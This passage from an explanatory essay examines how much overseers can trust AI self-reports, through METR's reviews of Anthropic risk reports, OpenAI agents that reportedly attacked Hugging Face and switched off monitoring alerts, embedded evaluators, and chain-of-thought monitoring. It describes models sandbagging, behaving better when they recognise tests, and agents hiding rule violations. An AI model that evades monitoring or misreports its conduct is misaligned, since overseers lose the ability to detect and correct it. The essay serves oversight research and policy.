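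METR agreed that the risk was low, but found the second claim imprecise. A model might have to write out its reasoning to plan a complicated act of sabotage, but it might not have to do so to notice that it was being tested, or to act on a bad goal without much thought. METR calls this "instinctual" reasoning and thought that Anthropic's tests could have missed it, particularly if training had put pressure on the chain of thought. Bürger and colleagues later found something similar, on a much smaller scale, in their thyroid experiment. METR still thought it unlikely that Opus 4 was reasoning this way to a significant degree.

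Other parts of the argument seemed weak. Anthropic reasoned that a misaligned model would gain little by pretending to be less capable, since Anthropic would then use it less and give it fewer chances to do harm. METR replied that such a model might prefer to avoid detection and wait for a better opportunity. Anthropic had also treated the model's vulnerability to manipulative prompts as a sign that it couldn't carry out complex plans. But a person can be easy to fool and still be good at planning, and METR considered the vulnerability barely any evidence.

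Anthropic revised the report in response. An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version listed 3 and 9. Some of the issues in the final version were new, so the revisions seem to have dealt with more than 11 of the earlier ones.

In March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. It again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. This time its main concern was that the model might have behaved better in Anthropic's tests because it recognised them as tests. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that those tests had missed, which suggested there might be more. It considered several of the report's supporting claims weak without further analysis. Within three weeks, Anthropic sent METR a revised report, which METR also reviewed.

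METR was more critical in May 2026, when it examined Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how its staff used the models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because it had too few respondents, its answer options were too coarse, and its wording could have skewed the answers. METR had also found in earlier research that people answering such surveys are often poorly calibrated. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no.

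A missing answer can matter a lot in a small survey. Suppose the benefits office asks ten caseworkers whether they know of any refusals that went out unchecked. Nine say no, one doesn't reply, and the office reports that none of the ten knew of any. The caseworker who didn't reply may be the only one who knew of any. Even if all nine were honest and the office had picked them at random from a large staff, it could be 95% confident only that fewer than about 28% of its caseworkers knew of an unchecked refusal.

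METR judged that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion, and said it would probably have disagreed with that conclusion if the report had been its only evidence. METR still agreed, because its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research in key fields and nobody had publicly reported the model doing so.

METR therefore accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion all three times, but the second and third times it relied partly on evidence from outside the reports. In March it wrote that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Such evidence is useful to an outsider reviewing a report afterwards, but it doesn't exist yet when a developer is deciding whether to release a model. It is also weaker if incidents take a long time to come to light, as the Hugging Face attack did. The three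 reports covered different models and risks, so METR's harsher assessment in May doesn't necessarily mean that Anthropic's arguments had become worse in general.

METR also tried comparing several developers at once. For its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models, read their chains of thought and examine non-public evidence. METR looked at whether AI agents could deliberately cause harm inside these companies. It organised its findings by what agents were able to do, why they might do it and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them. Each company received a private report and could then approve which non-public evidence METR included in the public one. Readers can be fairly sure that METR believed what it published, but they can't tell what a company kept out.

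### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Outside investigators also depend on people inside a company to explain its data. METR spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Its main technical contact was Tomek Korbak. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Korbak and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Two of the three had worked on the Hugging Face investigation.

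OpenAI's research leaders explained the firings in a public statement, which Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* reproduces. They wrote that an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers had described. They denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns and said OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for doing so. They gave no details, saying that OpenAI generally keeps employment matters private.

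The researchers dispute this. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes Korbak as writing that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but did not specify what he had said or put anything in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He had been warning for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning, and believes these warnings were the real reason he was fired. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Balesni wrote that he believed the three were "fired for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI".

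The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal article, which the Hindustan Times reprinted as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. After a news site published claims about the secret design of GPT-6 Astra on 1 September, OpenAI started looking for the source. Security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used the messaging app Signal, set to delete messages automatically, to talk to an outside researcher. Balesni says that OpenAI's investigators named the outside researcher as Ryan Greenblatt, who had taken part in METR's investigation, and that they suspected him of the leak. Greenblatt denies being the source, and all three researchers deny ever sharing confidential information outside OpenAI.

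OpenAI told the newspaper that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about a proposal for keeping models' reasoning visible, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. Wang's case seems to have been different. She says OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. By her account, she had asked OpenAI to remove that access nearly a year earlier, then opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the access itself was not the problem.

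Both sides agree that the three researchers had raised safety concerns and that Korbak had used Signal to talk to an outsider. They disagree about whether the three broke OpenAI's rules and why it dismissed them. Even if the researchers did break the rules, that would not settle why they were dismissed, because an employer can dismiss someone for a violation it would have overlooked in an employee who caused it less trouble.

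The test of causal dependence used for a model's report also applies here. Would OpenAI have dismissed employees who had handled information in the same way but never raised concerns? Would it have dismissed these three for their concerns if they had used only approved channels? Nobody can rerun a dismissal with one factor removed, as the benefits office can rerun a claim without the caseworker's note. The nearest substitute would be to compare how OpenAI treated other employees who messaged outsiders on Signal, but OpenAI has not published the records needed. Some of the most relevant evidence may no longer exist, because the messages were deleted automatically.

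Dated internal documents could help, as they did in the US census case. They might show that managers were planning the dismissals before the leak investigation began, or that the investigation came first and found serious violations. But if both motives were present, even the managers who made the decision might not be able to say how much each one counted.

The dismissals could make OpenAI harder to investigate whichever reason is true. Korbak told the Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside organisations or raise safety concerns. Korbak also wants companies to write clear rules for how staff may deal with auditors. OpenAI says it encourages internal debate and is finalising contracts with outside assessors. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes Wang as worrying that employees "will be too afraid to tell the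 auditors what's really going on". If so, even an assessor who works in OpenAI's offices and has access to its files might not learn which files to ask for.

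## How much can regulators and overseers rest on a self-report?

An assessor who hears of no problems inside a company can't tell whether there were none or whether people kept quiet. Overseers of AI agents have the same difficulty with a report that lists no faults, though with agents it is easier to work out how much evidence such a report gives that there were none.

### Admissions and silence

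Suppose the benefits office's agents make 10,000 decisions and break a rule in 100 of them. After each decision, the agent must report any rule it broke. Agents falsely report a violation in 2% of the 9,900 decisions that broke no rule. The table compares agents that report 80% of their violations with agents that report 20%.

| | Agents admit 80% | Agents admit 20% |
|---|---|---|
| True admissions | 80 | 20 |
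| False admissions | 198 | 198 |
| Chance that an admission is true | 29% | 9% |
| Violations among decisions with no admission | 20 of 9,722 | 80 of 9,782 |
| Chance of a violation after silence | 0.2% | 0.8% |

Most admissions are false in both columns, because clean decisions are so common that the 2% of them with false admissions outnumber the real violations. The office therefore shouldn't overturn a decision just because the agent confessed, but it should review decisions with confessions first. Even in the second column, reviewing the 218 admissions would uncover 20 violations, compared with about two in 218 decisions picked at random.

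How strongly an agent's silence suggests compliance depends heavily on the share of violations that agents admit. Silence lowers the chance of a violation from 1% to 0.2% if agents admit 80% of violations, but only to 0.8% if they admit 20%. The office can't learn that share even by checking every admission, because 20 confirmed admissions could come from 25 violations or from 100.

To find out, caseworkers would have to review some of the silent decisions. A random 1,000 would contain about two violations in the first case and about eight in the second. The office could also set up violations on purpose, for instance by giving the agent 100 claims with payslips that won't open and counting how often it reports deciding without the payslip. That needs fewer reviews, but an agent that recognises a test may report more honestly than it would on real claims.

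A good average can also hide a bad rate for the violations that matter most. Suppose 90 of the 100 violations are skipped documents, and the agents admit 79 of them. In the other 10, an old caseworker's note improperly tipped the decision, and the agents admit only one. The overall rate is still 80%. But when an agent reports no violation, the chance that a note tipped the decision falls only from 0.10% to 0.09%, so a claimant with a note in her file learns almost nothing from the agent's silence.

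The rate can also change. If the office pays its supplier a bonus when the agent reports few violations, the supplier has a reason to train the agent to report fewer, whether or not it commits fewer.

### What European law asks for

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract, relying on an automated credit assessment by the agency Dun & Bradstreet. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a blog post on the case, notes that her credit score was good, which made the refusal hard to understand. An Austrian court found that the agency had broken the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, by failing to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved". The court that had to enforce this decision then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) what the agency should tell her.

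In February 2025, the CJEU ruled in case C-203/22 that a company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how, according to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, because few people could understand it. The court added that it could be appropriate to tell her how much a change in her data would have changed the result.

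The word "actually" means that a plausible reason isn't enough. If the benefits office were in the EU and this rule covered its decisions, it couldn't comply by copying the agent's paragraph about income when the note had changed the outcome. The court's suggestion about changed data is useful because the office can follow it by rerunning the claim. But the office would choose which data to change, so it could truthfully tell the claimant that £30 less income a month would have led to a grant without mentioning that removing the note would have too.

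*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (CJEU, 2025) provides for an outside check in one situation. A company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. Otherwise, the person normally gets her explanation from the organisation whose decision she is disputing. The judgment lists "verification of the accuracy of the information provided" among its subjects, but a person with only one explanation has little to verify it against. *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) proved that a single explanation can't stop a remote service from lying about its reasons, much as a club bouncer can turn someone away and give a false reason. An advice centre with letters from hundreds of claimants would be better placed to check, since it might find two people with the same income and opposite decisions.

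This right covers decisions made solely by automated means, so the office's statement that staff check every refusal matters legally. A claimant may not have the right if a caseworker really decides each claim. She may have it if the caseworker only glances at the letter, but she would first have to show that the office's account of its own procedure is wrong.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers more decisions, because it also applies when a person decides on the basis of an AI system's output. According to Agent Liability EU's guide *EU AI Act Article 86*, anyone significantly affected by such a decision can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The organisation using the system must answer, with the help of instructions from the company that built it, so the benefits office would be explaining a system it didn't make.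 Article 86 doesn't require anyone to test the explanation, so an explanation could be clear but give the wrong reason without anyone noticing.

It is unclear when people can start using this right. Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. A package of amendments called the AI Omnibus then postponed much of the Act. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the rules that classify systems as high-risk, and the duties attached to them, now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment and access to essential services. Article 86 is in a different chapter, which the postponement doesn't mention, so on paper it seems to have applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying them don't apply yet, so in practice people probably can't rely on it before December 2027. For a benefits office,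 the wait might be longer. While the Omnibus was only a proposal, the law firm Kennedys wrote in *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* that high-risk systems used by public authorities would have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

### What American law asks for

The main state laws on advanced AI govern how developers manage risk in general, and give no one a right to an explanation of a particular decision. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days of discovering them. OpenAI has published a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices align with the Act.

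SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but makes an exception for statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. It therefore deters lying more than ignorance. In early July 2026, OpenAI's leaders might honestly have denied that its agents were communicating. A court would have to decide whether their ignorance was reasonable, given that some of their staff knew. The Act doesn't require an independent audit, which might have uncovered the communication.

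New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies on published safety plans and on incident reports, which are due within 72 hours. In both states the deadline runs from when the developer learns of the incident, so neither would have shortened the nine days between the first break-in at Hugging Face and OpenAI's discovery that its own agents were responsible. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that some members of Congress have proposed requiring developers of the most powerful models to submit them for independent security audits.

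California is also using older law. On 16 November 2026, its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents, at least 80 by his count. He accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and of misleading consumers about how safely it tested its models. The second accusation treats an inaccurate self-report as unlawful in itself, but the state made it only after the harm had occurred. No court has ruled on either accusation. OpenAI's spokesman told the Associated Press that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand what its models did, and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer has (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

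Unlike a claimant with a refusal letter, a state can demand documents. But The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages. If that is accurate, the subpoenas gave the state little beyond OpenAI's own account of itself.

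### Evaluators inside the company

Developers have offered to let outsiders check more of what they say. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring independent evaluators into the company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised them "employee-like access". Later that month, executives of six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), the accord includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". An evaluator mostly tests models and safeguards, while an auditor checks whether an organisation follows a standard. NPR notes that evaluators still have no uniform set of rules, and an auditor would have trouble working without one.

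On 16 November, the day of California's lawsuit, OpenAI signed agreements with its first four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. OpenAI says their work will complement its safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use, much like the risk reports that METR reviewed for Anthropic. Unlike with a general assurance, an outsider can test each claim separately.

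Apollo will test four such claims, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The first is that training gave models no incentive for subversion, meaning covertly working against their developers' intentions. The others are that demanding tests don't provoke subversion, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. The third claim depends on the fourth, because seeing no attempts is reassuring only to the extent that OpenAI would have seen them if they had happened. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. According to the Associated Press's account of the complaint, OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off.

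The terms of publication affect what readers can learn from the results. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask for removals because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal, which is valuable because readers can then distinguish a lack of findings from a restriction on publishing them.

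METR and Redwood Research worked under stricter terms in a pilot at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that each sent one researcher, who worked under escort on OpenAI's devices. They found several new weaknesses in the monitoring system, so OpenAI's own account of its monitoring would have been too favourable without their review. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what it removed. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood haven't verified this, so the claim still rests on OpenAI's self-report.

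Critics think the new programme falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time.

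The projects are also narrow in scope. Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's alignment tests and can't publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally. METR will study misbehaviour in one large training run, although it had proposed a broader survey. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. thezvi welcomes all four projects but points out that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. An auditor would ask about this, and it is where an organisation's account of itself is most likely to differ from what its staff do.

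Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight* cites two unnamed people who said that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' reports as late as 5 October. Anthropic says it lets evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish but reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI says it doesn't seek approval over full reports. Both companies choose their own evaluators. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC in *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that part of the problem is who pays the evaluators.

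### Incident reports and whistleblowers

The first evaluators will work with OpenAI for only a few weeks or months, but incidents can happen at any time, so regulators also need companies to report them. OpenAI published a framework for disclosing incidents in September 2026 and promised to lean towards disclosure even when it isn't sure an incident matters. Reuters notes that AI companies have often disclosed such incidents weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers found them.

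Those outside discoveries can help a regulator estimate how many incidents a developer leaves out. Suppose the developer has reported 30 incidents in total, and researchers independently find 20, of which the developer had already reported 12. If those 20 are typical, the developer reports about 60% of its incidents, which suggests a total of about 50. The real total is probably higher, because outsiders tend to find the most visible incidents, which the developer is also most likely to notice and report.

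Whistleblowers can reveal incidents that a company knows about but hasn't disclosed. SB 53 forbids large developers to retaliate against certain safety staff who report serious dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with power to act. It doesn't list outside evaluators among those recipients, so an OpenAI employee who warned Apollo might lack that protection. OpenAI would also hear of the conversation unless it had approved her as a contact. Few people would want to take that risk after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in the autumn. Even full protection would help only with problems that somebody inside has noticed. Nobody at OpenAI could have reported the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening, because nobody there had detected it.

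### One layer of evidence or false assurance?

Some researchers want to use models' self-reports, including their written reasoning, as one layer of oversight among several. Others worry that people will trust these reports too much. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn of a "false sense of transparency", especially where users tend to trust a coherent rationale. They updated the 2025 survey of 1,000 papers using a stricter standard, and counted 217 that based a method or a safety argument on the assumption that written reasoning reflects what the model computed. In 31 of them, the assumption supported human oversight, the detection of deception or a claim that a system was safe to deploy. The share was higher in medicine, at 14 papers out of 35. GPT-4o sorted the papers from excerpts, and the researchers did extra checks on the medical, legal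 and robotics papers.

Barez and colleagues ask that each step of a model's written reasoning matter to the conclusion, that the conclusion depend on the reasoning, and that the reasoning be logically sound and include every critical cause, though not everything the model computes. They think it is fair to hold models to a higher standard than people, who also explain themselves badly, because investigators can test a person's account against documents, whereas people often accept a model's reasoning with no such test. They add that training can teach a model to hide its aims, and that researchers are allowed to inspect a model's activations in a way that nobody is allowed to inspect a person's brain. The last point is weaker in practice because the tools for this, as they admit, are expensive and don't yet work well on the largest models.

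Barez and colleagues agree with supporters of monitoring on more than their paper's title suggests. They accept that a monitor can benefit from incomplete reasoning as long as some sign of bad intent appears in it. In terms of the arithmetic above, they accept the value of admissions but object to relying on silence. Supporters of monitoring reply that a model must write out its reasoning to do something difficult, so the absence of an admission is stronger evidence on hard tasks. Barez and colleagues grant that this may be true of some tasks, but note that a model might use its written reasoning for one prompt and write reasoning that doesn't affect its answer for another. They want researchers to test this task by task, which amounts to measuring the admission rate for each kind of case.

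How much a self-report adds as a layer of oversight also depends on which violations the other layers miss. Suppose the agents admit 80 of 100 violations and a check of the logs also catches 80. If the misses are unrelated, only about 4 violations escape both. If both miss the same 20, the self-report adds nothing. This overlap is quite likely in the benefits office. An unopened payslip leaves a gap in the log that the agent can also see, but a note's influence on a decision may show up in neither the log nor the agent's report.

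A weak layer of oversight does harm when it replaces a better one. Suppose the office has caseworkers review 500 random decisions a month, then stops because the agents' reports look honest. In the 20% case, the agents would still be hiding 80 violations in every 10,000 decisions, and the office would have given up its only way to find out. This seems to me the more serious part of Barez and colleagues' warning, and it applies even if the reports are of some use.

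### Sorting decisions by stakes and by how easily they can be checked

A regulator or overseer can decide how far to rely on each statement in a self-report by asking how much harm the statement would do if it were false and how hard it would be to check.

| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Low stakes | The agent reports that it sent a reminder. The office accepts this and samples the log. | The agent explains why it sent one reminder before another. The office treats the reason as a hint. |
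| High stakes | The agent reports that it read every payslip before refusing a claim. Software compares this with the log before the letter goes out. | The agent reports that an old note played no part in a refusal. A caseworker decides the claim afresh, without the agent's reasons or the note. |

Where the stakes are high and checking is easy, the office barely needs the self-report. The comparison with the log takes almost no effort, so the office can run it on every refusal, provided the agent can't alter the log. An admission is still useful because it may reveal a problem that nobody wrote a check for.

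The agent's statements about why it refused a claim are the hardest to check. The rule for passing uncertain refusals to a caseworker may miss a refusal that a note influenced, because the agent may still be confident, and rerunning the claim can't settle what happened in a single decision. The caseworker in the table should work from the original documents, because a page of fluent reasons could sway her as it swayed the readers in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments.

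The office could also remove old notes from the files before the agent reads them, so it would no longer need to ask whether a note had influenced a refusal. Developers can similarly limit what an agent is able to do, so that less depends on whether it would report its own misconduct. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI promised "more isolated" test environments, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). An outside evaluator could test that promise by trying to escape from one of these environments.
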